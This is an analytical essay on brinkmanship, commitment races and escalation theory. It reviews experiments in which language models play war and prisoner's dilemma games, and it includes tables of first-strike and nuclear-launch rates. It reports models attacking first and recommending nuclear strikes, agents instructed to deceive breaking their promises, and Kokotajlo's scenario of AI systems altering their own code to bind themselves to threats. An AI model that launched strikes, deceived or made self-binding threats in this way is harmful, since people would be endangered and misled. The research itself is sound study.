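Scholars dispute whether governments practice brinkmanship. Powell cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and manipulated that risk to influence Soviet choices. Reiter (2025) argues in *Brinkmanship* that states don't engage in brinkmanship. Gleditsch, reviewing Reiter's book, reports that the historical record contains essentially no cases of inadvertent escalation or of successful coercion through brinkmanship.

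Powell replied to earlier sceptics that brinkmanship requires only that backing down look worse than the danger, not that anyone welcome the danger. That is reasonable, but it doesn't provide the missing examples of brinkmanship working. In an AI simulation, at least, the designer can decide whether events can slip out of control, and Payne's accident rule allows them to.

### How much risk is worth running?

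Suppose a player loses 20 points by conceding, 100 in a disaster, and none by winning. If the player stands firm, there is a risk r of disaster, and otherwise the rival yields. Standing firm then loses the player 100r points on average, which is less than the 20 lost by conceding as long as r is below 0.2.

Now suppose that a deadline makes defeat final and raises the player's loss from it to 60. The limit rises to 0.6 because defeat is now much worse, while disaster is just as bad as before and the player is no fonder of risk. The deadline wouldn't have this effect if the player could later recover the lost position.

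Powell's formula also allows for the value of winning. A state's resolve, meaning the largest risk it would run to be sure of prevailing, is

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

where w is the value of winning, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. If winning is worth 20 in the example, the limits become 0.33 and 0.67.

These limits assume that the rival will yield if disaster doesn't strike. Suppose instead that it yields only with probability q, and that the player will concede if it doesn't. With winning worth nothing again, standing firm is worthwhile if

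100r + s(1 − r)(1 − q) < s

which gives these limits:

| Chance that the rival yields (q) | Highest acceptable risk if defeat costs 20 | Highest acceptable risk if defeat costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75 per cent | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 50 per cent | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 25 per cent | 0.06 | 0.27 |

When a losing player faces a deadline, a one-in-four chance that its opponent gives way justifies more risk than certain victory did without the deadline. A leading player can therefore be badly surprised if it expects the losing player to stay as cautious as it was early on. This happened to GPT-5.2's opponents in several of Payne's games.

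Players in a brinkmanship game usually take on risk one turn at a time. Suppose each turn brings a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and a player loses 100 points in a disaster, 20 in a defeat and none in a victory. Staying for one more turn is then worthwhile if the rival has at least a 21 per cent chance of yielding during it. Risks already survived don't affect this calculation, so a player could keep finding one more turn worthwhile and stay for ten. Ten turns carry a 40 per cent chance of disaster, which the player would never have accepted at the start, even for certain victory. The player should lower its estimate of the chance that the rival will yield as the turns pass, because a rival that has already refused nine times is probably unwilling to yield at all.

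### When nobody knows who will yield

If both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side knows it will eventually have to back down, so it does better to do so at once, before there is any danger. In Powell's model, crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. Each side then escalates in the hope that the other will quit, and each time the other refuses, learns that its opponent is more resolute than it had thought.

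Powell treats brinkmanship as an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the risk they had reached when the loser dropped out, so a side that is sure to lose won't bid.

In Powell's model, states run much less risk than their resolve would allow. In one example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the most risk the other will accept is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It would accept a 10 per cent risk for certain victory, but holding out a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning. The danger is greatest when each side has good reason to think it might be the more resolute one, and it falls if one side becomes convinced that the other is more resolute.

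In the model from *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987), the side with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) presents a model in which reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

In the 2003 model, how long a state holds out depends on its reputation as well as its resolve, because a state with a tough reputation can expect its rival to quit sooner. A bluffer with a tough reputation may therefore win by outlasting a rival that cares more about the outcome.

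### Two bidders and a dollar

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. People join in because a dollar for ten cents is a bargain, but the auctioneer makes a profit once the top two bids total more than a dollar. If one person has bid $1.00 and the other 95 cents, the trailing bidder loses 95 cents by stopping. Bidding $1.05 may seem better, because it would reduce that loss to 5 cents if the other bidder then gave up. But the other bidder would now lose a dollar by stopping, and can reason in the same way.

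Each raise adds 10 cents to what the bidder must pay and might win a dollar. A raise is worth making if the rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping. This is as true at $20 as at 50 cents, so the bidding has no natural stopping point.

The sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of carrying on to justify what one has already spent, makes this sort of escalation worse, but a bidder can get into trouble without it. Someone who correctly ignores the money already lost compares a 10-cent raise with a whole dollar, and the raise looks cheap every time. The mistake may instead be overestimating the chance that the rival will stop, or joining the auction at all. A bidder can limit its losses by setting a maximum in advance, but only if it keeps to that maximum when one more raise looks attractive.

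In a long war, casualties and lost money accumulate like bids, and there is also a risk of disaster. That risk causes no losses if the disaster doesn't happen. Both sides in a nuclear crisis run the same risk, unlike Shubik's bidders, who each pay their own bid.

### Does a reputation for restraint deter?

A reputation for never striking first protects a player by giving its rival less reason to pre-empt. It works best alongside a reputation for retaliation, because a rival has a reason to attack a player known for never striking back. A tit-for-tat player has roughly this combination.

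In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then showed it. Its rivals believed it, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Payne concludes that being credibly passive invites aggression. That fits the theory, but the scoring could explain the losses more simply. The scoring favours the more forceful action, so a restrained player would lose ground even if neither side remembered anything about the other. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding a player's record from its rival and checking whether the rival still pressed as hard.

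### Does it help to seem mad?

President Nixon hoped his enemies in the Vietnam War would think him capable of anything, an idea that became known as the madman theory. *Outline of Lecture 9*, from a university course on brinkmanship, lists it under "strategic irrationality", next to vindictiveness. Schelling had explained that a threatener might benefit from appearing to underestimate its own losses, or to want revenge so badly that it doesn't care about them. The target of a threat can also benefit from seeming too stubborn or confused to understand it. Schelling thought real stubbornness might work best, since it is more convincing, though it leads to disaster if the threatener commits itself anyway.

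All of these are ways of seeming unable to yield, which is an advantage in chicken. But a madman who seems likely enough to attack for no reason gives a rival a reason to attack first, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. Madness also undermines the promise implied by a threat, that giving in will prevent the punishment. A rival has little reason to give in to someone who may punish it anyway.

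Google's Gemini 3 Flash described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns in Payne's simulation. It won 4 of its 12 games against other models, compared with 8 for Claude and 6 for GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence against the madman theory, because the three models differed in many other ways. The simulation's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of Gemini's talk about its reputation may have been part of playing its assigned role.

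### Do credible threats on both sides bring stability?

Two credible threats should keep the peace if both are of the form "if you attack, I will retaliate", since neither side then gains by attacking and neither has to carry out its threat. But if both sides say "give way or I will escalate", and both mean it, neither gives way and both escalate. A credible threat is more likely to be carried out when its condition is met, so whether it keeps the peace depends on the condition.

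Payne suggests that high mutual credibility can become a trap, pointing to a game between two copies of Claude. Both had strong records of credibility, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 had equally strong records and played for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With one game per pair, and different scenarios, these results can't establish the general effect of credibility. They do show that it is compatible with both outcomes, since a rival could rely on Claude to press forward or on GPT-5.2 to hold back.

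Nuclear stability can also encourage smaller conflicts, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. If neither side would dare to start a nuclear war, a border war may look safe. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) models a challenger that faces a trade-off between power and risk. The challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. In the model in Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and so how many chances there are for a nuclear accident. A country in that model may need more conventional forces when it takes the nuclear danger into account.

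### Hurrying to be first

If whoever commits first wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. Schelling imagined a society in which "cross my heart" is binding. The first person to make a firm offer gets the better of the bargain, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them bound to demands that can't both be met. Schelling thought fear of such a deadlock would discourage people from committing themselves. He also called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves.

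Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, without regard to how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of its rival's commitment, even if the rival committed earlier. A rival's commitment can influence an agent only after the agent learns about it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other. Each therefore makes its most important decision while knowing little about its rival.

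Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have different ideas of a fair bargain. The first follows the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they must divide 10 tonnes of fuel, and the first system has room for only 5. The Nash solution gives each system 5 tonnes, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 3.3 and the second 6.7. If each insists on its own rule, they demand 11.7 tonnes in total, and each sees the other as a bully it has resolved to punish.

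One objection is that a clever agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards agents for committing before they have had time to think carefully. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars over them. He replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to be persuaded to commit before the others do would fall for other bad arguments too, and so be incapable of much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

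*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, proposed that an agent could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent a disaster when two sides' demands conflict only slightly. This assumes that the agents have already raced to commit and that their demands are nearly compatible.

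The models in Payne's simulation couldn't have run such a race, because they chose their actions anew each turn and weren't bound by what they had announced the turn before.

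## Do language models strike first in simple attack games?

Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, so it is a narrow but clean test of whether a model strikes first. Copies of a single model played each game, and Chupilkin counted it as a war if any of them attacked within ten periods. The baseline version had two agents that couldn't communicate and didn't know how many periods there would be. Each of the other versions made one change, adding a third agent, revealing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times.

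| Percentage of games ending in war | Baseline | Three players | Ten known periods | Messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All four models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

The gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet is too large to be luck. GPT-5 kept the peace in 3 of its 80 games. Sonnet kept it in all 40 of its baseline and message games, but went to war in 6 of 20 games with three players and in all 20 games with a known ending. Sonnet seems to hold back until the game puts it under pressure. Every player in those games was Sonnet, so Sonnet struck first in every war and was not responding to another model's aggression.

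Each figure comes from only 20 games, so smaller differences mean less. A model that went to war in one game out of eight on average would still have about a 7 per cent chance of playing 20 games without a war.

### Nearly every war began at once

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period and the other in the second. Of the 29 games that reached the second period, 28 stayed peaceful to the end, so in practice the baseline measures a single decision, whether to attack in the first period. An agent choosing in that period knows nothing about how its rival behaves, so these attacks were unprovoked. The game also has no step between peace and war, so agents couldn't escalate gradually.

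Both agents attacked in 27 of the 52 baseline wars, and only one attacked in the other 25, even though the two agents were copies of the same model and had almost the same prompt. Because either agent can start a war, the war rate exaggerates how aggressive each agent is. War broke out in 65 per cent of the baseline games, but only 79 of the 160 agents, or 49 per cent, attacked. If copies choose independently, GPT-5's war rate of 95 per cent requires each copy to attack only about 78 per cent of the time. The copies do seem to have chosen independently, since the same calculation for all four models predicts 26 games in which both agents attack, and there were 27.

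Adding a third player raises the war rate even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. If every agent had kept attacking at its baseline rate, the average war rate would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. It rose to 81.3 per cent, and Sonnet accounts for most of the extra rise. The number of attackers is better evidence that agents became more willing to attack. The 240 agents in the three-player games launched 149 attacks, compared with about 118 expected at their baseline rates. All three agents attacked in 33 of the 65 wars. The greater willingness to attack fits the theory, since each agent now needed two rivals to hold back instead of one.

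Every version of the game lasted ten periods. When Chupilkin told the agents this, all 80 games ended in war. Sixty wars began in the first period, 18 between periods 3 and 9, and only one in period 10, when agents exploiting only the last round would have attacked. Gemini reasoned backwards from the last period to the first and concluded that it should attack immediately, and GPT-5 gave a shorter version of the same argument. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow from a ranking of outcomes alone, which is all the agents had, so the models may have recognised a textbook problem and given its standard answer.

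Twenty of the known-horizon wars began after the first period, the same number as Sonnet fought. Chupilkin reports the timing only for the four models together, so it's unclear whether Sonnet was the only model that waited.

### Peace before anyone had read a message

Letting agents send non-binding public messages cut the war rate from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini became much more peaceful, while GPT-5 went from 19 wars to 18.

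Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars to messages helping agents build shared expectations and trust, but the timing of the wars counts against this. Messages went into a public log that agents could read only from the following period, so no agent had read one when it made its first choice. The whole improvement came in that first period, when wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them. By the time agents could read a message, the game was either over or still peaceful, and each version had just one later war.

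Something the agents had from the start must therefore have reduced the number of wars. Perhaps the prospect of talking made peace seem achievable, or perhaps a prompt that mentions communication reads like a description of a cooperative game. An experimenter could separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the messages by telling agents they can communicate but never delivering any messages.

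The messages do differ in style. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and Gemini about the long-term gains from peace. GPT-5 openly argued for attacking in 48.6 per cent of its messages, but in some games it also proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period in advance, so that neither side would need to fear a surprise. The weakness of this rule is that an agent planning to attack does better by keeping quiet.

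### What the agents wrote about their choices

GPT-5 often justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst outcome. The worst an attacker can get is a mutual attack, which ranks third of the four outcomes, while an agent that holds back risks the fourth. This is maximin reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It doesn't require believing that the rival is likely to attack. Sonnet wrote instead that an attack would give up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for one best outcome and the end of the game.

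Sonnet treated each peaceful period as valuable in itself, while GPT-5 treated the ranking as a description of how the whole game turns out. The prompt allows both readings, and attacking is the textbook answer under GPT-5's. GPT-5's high war rate may therefore come from how it interpreted an ambiguous rule rather than from a general tendency to attack.

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' rationales by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8 per cent were about cooperating when the end of the game was unknown, and 27.9 per cent were about caution or pre-emption. The share about caution or pre-emption rose to 34.4 per cent with a third player. Backward induction appeared in 1.2 per cent of rationales in the baseline and 27.3 per cent when agents knew which round was last.

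These figures are a poor guide to why agents attacked. Each agent wrote a rationale every period, so a peaceful game produced 20 rationales, while a game that ended in war in the first period produced only 2. The baseline games would have produced 666 rationales, of which 106 came from games that ended in war and 400 came from Sonnet, which never attacked. About 186 rationales were classed as cautious or pre-emptive, so agents evidently wrote at least 80 of those in games in which nobody attacked.

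### The same dilemma with neutral labels

Chupilkin checked that no single model accounted for the results by dropping each in turn and by adjusting for differences between models. The prompt had only one basic wording, so these checks can't show whether the results depend on it. Chupilkin argues that nobody could sample from all possible prompts, and that even trivial changes of wording might make it a different experiment. That's fair, but it would still be useful to know whether the results change when the prompt gives numerical payoffs or renames the actions.

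*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a separate experiment. It used a prisoner's dilemma with the same ranking of outcomes but called the actions L and R. If both players choose L, they get 3 points each, and if both choose R, they get 1 each. If only one chooses R, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt includes the rule that points add up over rounds. R corresponds to "attack", although the game continues after someone plays it.

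GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both opened with L in all 50 trials. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, both chose R in all 50. In actual games with a known length of ten rounds, GPT-5 played L for nine rounds and R in the last, while Claude played L throughout. In Chupilkin's games, Sonnet had gone to war every time the ending was known.

Both models can therefore find the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma, but neither gives it automatically when the game repeats. Pal and colleagues changed several things at once, including the labels, the numbers and what happens after a betrayal, so their results don't show which change made GPT-5 peaceful. The simplest test would be to add a line to Chupilkin's prompt stating that payoffs accumulate. Claude doesn't seem to have weighed the value of future rounds very carefully, since it opened with L every time, whether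 the chance of the game ending after each round was 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to the prompt for the repeated game. The table gives the number of cooperative openings out of 50.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
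| "Think about winning." | 0 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The second and third rows reverse the contrast in Chupilkin's games. GPT-5 kept cooperating when the prompt asked it to maximise its own points or think about winning, while Claude stopped completely. The request to maximise points hardly changes the task, since the prompt already described the point total as the agent's final reward. Claude may have read the request as a hint about what sort of player to be.

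### Newer models

Models still differ when the actions have neutral labels. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, labelling the actions with randomly chosen letters and stating the number of rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Those two figures aren't quite comparable. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, some of which never cooperate, and only once in each pairing. The smaller models also played each other. First-round choices are a fairer comparison because neither player has seen the other's move. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 per cent of the time in every round, including the first, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in the first round at least 99 per cent of the time. In the last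 round of games known to last ten rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

A company's earlier models don't help much in predicting how its next one will play. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, both smaller OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. Chupilkin gives no version numbers for Sonnet and Gemini, so those results are hard to apply to any particular model.

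Claude's restraint also depends on the situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models one decision each, in the last round of a war over a fictional resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against a rival without nuclear weapons, and the country's leaders expected it to win. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory without retaliation. The rival was already waging full-scale conventional war, so this tests first nuclear use, not the first attack. The figures are for English prompts, with 30 runs per scenario.

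| Percentage of runs with a launch | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 launched even when it was far ahead and about to win, while Opus launched only when it would otherwise lose. Sonnet 4.6 behaved much more like GPT-5.2 than Chupilkin's results for Sonnet would suggest, but its launch rate fell from 93 to 17 per cent when Touchent gave it the level scenario in Japanese. In the winning scenario, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. *More at Stake* (2026) also treats payoff design and language as strong influences on how models behave in cooperation dilemmas.

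### Where cooperation is cheap to try

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents cooperated without communicating. The study mainly used Google's Gemini Pro, which is from the same family as the model that went to war in 90 per cent of Chupilkin's baseline games. One of the games was Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce, and every unit becomes less profitable as total output rises. In the version with two equal firms, each firm's profit is its own output × (15 − combined output).

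If both firms produce 5, each earns 25, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If both cut output to 3.75, each earns 28.1. But a firm that produces 5 while its rival produces 3.75 earns 31.3, and the rival earns 23.4. If these are the only two output levels available, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Chupilkin's ranking.

In one run, both agents started by producing 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round five both were producing 3.75. The agent that cut first lost just one point by doing so, earning 24 instead of 25. In Chupilkin's game, an agent that holds back against an attacker gets the worst possible outcome and never has another turn. A model could reasonably test a rival's goodwill in the output game and refuse to in Chupilkin's.

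The agents also had a good deal of help in the other game, where they bid for shares of a fixed resource and each received a share in proportion to its bid. Both agents save money if both bid low. The prompt included this point under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", followed by advice to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative rival and punish an exploitative one. The agents' success shows that they could carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that they would have thought of it on their own.

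Agents given a plainer Cournot prompt, which asked only for the highest total over all rounds, changed their output very slowly, and their final output depended on their starting output. Yao and colleagues found that agents in the resource game settled on the competitive equilibrium when the prompt asked about "THIS round only". Cooperation also faded as the last round approached, and it failed in larger groups that could see only the combined total.

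### Does it matter that the rival is a copy?

Chupilkin's agents played copies of themselves, but the prompt didn't mention this. The omission could in principle matter a great deal, because two copies that were certain to make the same choice would both do best by not attacking.

Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They found that models cooperate more when they believe the other player's choices will match their own, and that they cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices match as with a copy of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, also from ICML 2026, reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to signs of similarity.

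In Chupilkin's baseline, a GPT-5 agent would have been wrong to rely on its copy to make the same choice. The copies acted as if they were choosing independently, so an agent told that its rival was also GPT-5 would mainly have learned that the rival was likely to attack.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions. A model's behaviour was still partly predictable. Using only 5 to 10 test scenarios per model, their method explained about half of the variation in unseen decisions, and 70 per cent in the best case.

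## Why does a conflict continue once it has begun?

Chupilkin's games ended at the first attack, so they can't show what a model does after a rival attacks it. Most conflicts continue past that point. Two players that would never start a fight can keep one going for a long time after an accident, a misreading or a single test of the other's patience. How long it lasts depends on how each player responds to the other's last move.

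### One mistake between two fair players

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, play continues after an attack. The payoffs in each round are the ones used earlier: 3 points each if both players hold back, 5 for attacking alone, 0 for the victim and 1 each if both attack. Studies of this game usually call holding back "cooperating" and attacking "defecting".

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the rival defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Generous tit-for-tat works like tit-for-tat but randomly cooperates after some defections. None of the three defects first on purpose.

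A conflict can begin by mistake, since even a language model that nearly always cooperates will occasionally defect. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by accident. In the next round, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A retaliates while B cooperates. They keep taking turns defecting until another error happens, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting in the same round.

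To see where this leads, let c be the chance that a player cooperates in a given round and e the chance of an error, which turns either move into its opposite. A player cooperates next time if its rival has just cooperated and it makes no error, or if its rival has just defected and an error spoils the retaliation:

next c = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

In the long run the cooperation rate c settles at one half, the only constant value that satisfies the equation, however rare the errors are. All four outcomes become equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. The error rate only affects how soon this happens. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the players still cooperate 91 per cent of the time in round 10, but only 57 per cent in round 100.

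Grim trigger does worse because a pair defects almost permanently after its first mistake. At the same error rate, half of all pairs make that mistake within about 35 rounds.

### How much forgiveness is safe?

A player that forgives every defection invites more of them. Suppose it forgives a share g. A rival that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points at once, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and gets 0 instead of 3, an average loss of 3(1 − g). The defection doesn't pay as long as

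3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1/3

A rival that instead defects in every round would earn 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, on average. That is below 3 as long as g is below one half, so the lower limit of one third applies. A player with these payoffs can forgive up to one defection in three without making defection profitable.

Forgiveness shortens feuds a great deal. If two players each forgive a third of defections, a single error leads to an average of three rounds with a defection, including the error itself. If they forgive 10 per cent, the average is ten.

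| Share of defections forgiven | Long-run cooperation with 1 per cent errors | With 10 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 92 per cent | 64 per cent |
| One third | 97 per cent | 79 per cent |

The limit of one third assumes that there will always be another round. If the game continues after each round only with probability δ, retaliation may never come, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 26 per cent when δ is 0.9 and 11 per cent when it is 0.75. Once δ is below two thirds, even ordinary tit-for-tat can't deter a defection, because it retaliates for only one round. Grim trigger, which punishes forever, still deters defection until δ falls below one half.

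A fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, corrects mistakes without relying on chance. It repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If two players use it and A defects by accident, A scores 5 and defects again, while B scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes after two bad rounds. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a rival that always defects.

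### Replies on a ladder

In a crisis with many levels of force, a reply can be stronger or weaker than the move it answers. In a simple model, every reply is a fixed multiple of the rival's last move. Starting from a level of 100, ten replies bring the level down to about 35 if the multiple is 0.9 and up to about 259 if it is 1.1, though each reply differs from the previous move by only 10%.

If the players have different multiples, the conflict grows when the product of the two is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose Arden answers every blow with 30 per cent more force and Belmar answers with 30 per cent less. The product is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so a conflict that starts at a level of 100 falls to 62 after ten replies, five from each player. If Belmar answers with only 20 per cent less force, the product is 1.04 and the level rises to 122 over the same ten replies. Belmar can therefore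 wind down a conflict with a rival that always overreacts this much, but only by keeping its own multiple below about 0.77.

A conflict can escalate even if neither side wants it to. If each government tries to match the other's last blow exactly but overestimates it by 10 per cent, each blow will be 1.1 times as large as the one before, and both governments can sincerely claim that they only responded in kind.

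Exact matching, the ladder's version of tit-for-tat, has a multiple of 1, so a mistake neither grows nor fades. The effects of new accidents, like those Payne built into the nuclear simulation, therefore add up. If accidents add 5 to every reply, exact matching raises the level from 100 to 150 over ten replies and the level keeps climbing, while a multiple of 0.9 brings it down toward 50. Replying with slightly less force limits how far accidents can raise the level, though it doesn't bring the level to zero.

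The model treats the rungs of an escalation ladder as quantities, which they aren't. It also leaves out the fact that ladders have a top and the possibility that a player's multiple rises as a deadline approaches. A multiple below 1 may also put a player at a disadvantage, since some games, including Payne's, award territory to whoever uses more force.

### Do language models forgive?

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues matched OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, much like a player using the grim trigger strategy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two other models of that period, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were especially forgiving in 100-round games against opponents that seldom defected.

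Those models are old, but some newer ones rarely forgive either. In the study of 25 models described earlier, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its rival had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its rival had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. Affonso argues that the occasional forgiveness of Anthropic's models prevents a permanent feud. However, two players that forgive 4.5 per cent of defections would take about 22 rounds on average to end a feud, and these games lasted only ten rounds. Opus also played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect, so forgiving them would often have been pointless.

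Human opponents make a better test because they can change their minds. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. When the two sides couldn't chat, cooperation broke down in 64.3 per cent of games, and the person defected first in 99.6 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60 per cent of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People punished defections less often, and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average.

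GPT-5.2 was therefore very reluctant to start a conflict and slow to end one. It could have been more lenient, because with the payoffs in this experiment (37, 30, 17 and 0), a player can forgive up to 56 per cent of defections before constant defection yields more than cooperation. But some of the long punishments may have been responses to continued defection. Tit-for-tat best described GPT-5.2's play without chat, and a tit-for-tat player defects for as long as its rival does. About 40 per cent of the people in the version without chat played as constant defectors.

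In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) come closest to testing the theory of errors. They had copies of Google's small Gemma 3 model play 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and used a program to reverse 10 per cent of the moves. They warned the models in the prompt that either player might sometimes take an unintended action.

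In one game without messages, two agents told only to maximise their payoff cooperated until round 6, when one defected to see how the other would react. They then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other defected in response. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. Tit-for-tat would have done better, because it would have occasionally returned to cooperation. Gemma stopped trying to cooperate because it treated the repeated retaliation as evidence of the rival's character.

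Across all the games between agents of this kind, messages raised the chance that an agent would return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection from 9 per cent to 22 per cent. When an agent can announce its next move, its rival doesn't have to work out from an unclear record whether the last defection was intended. In one game with messages, an agent admitted that it was defecting in that round and said it hoped both would cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round.

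Agents instructed to deceive promised cooperation over the same channel, then broke 84 per cent of those promises. A message can therefore end a feud only if the recipient has reason to believe it.

### When restrained players die out

Forgiveness rates differ when players compete to survive. In an evolutionary tournament, strategies that score well gain copies in the next phase, and those that score badly lose them.

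Suppose a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. A constant defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat, 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the others, while the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Two constant defectors earn 10 each. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21x on average and defection earns 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat does better once x is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A small group of retaliators can therefore take over a population of defectors, because its members do well with each other.

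Players that always cooperate score less than constant defectors in any mixture of the two. They can survive only if retaliators keep defectors rare. They may even endanger the retaliators, because they score as well as retaliators do when no one defects and can become common enough for defectors to spread again by exploiting them.

Retaliation is less effective in shorter matches. If matches last four rounds on average, tit-for-tat must make up a fifth of the population to beat defection. If a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, most matches last only one round, and tit-for-tat loses to defection however common it is.

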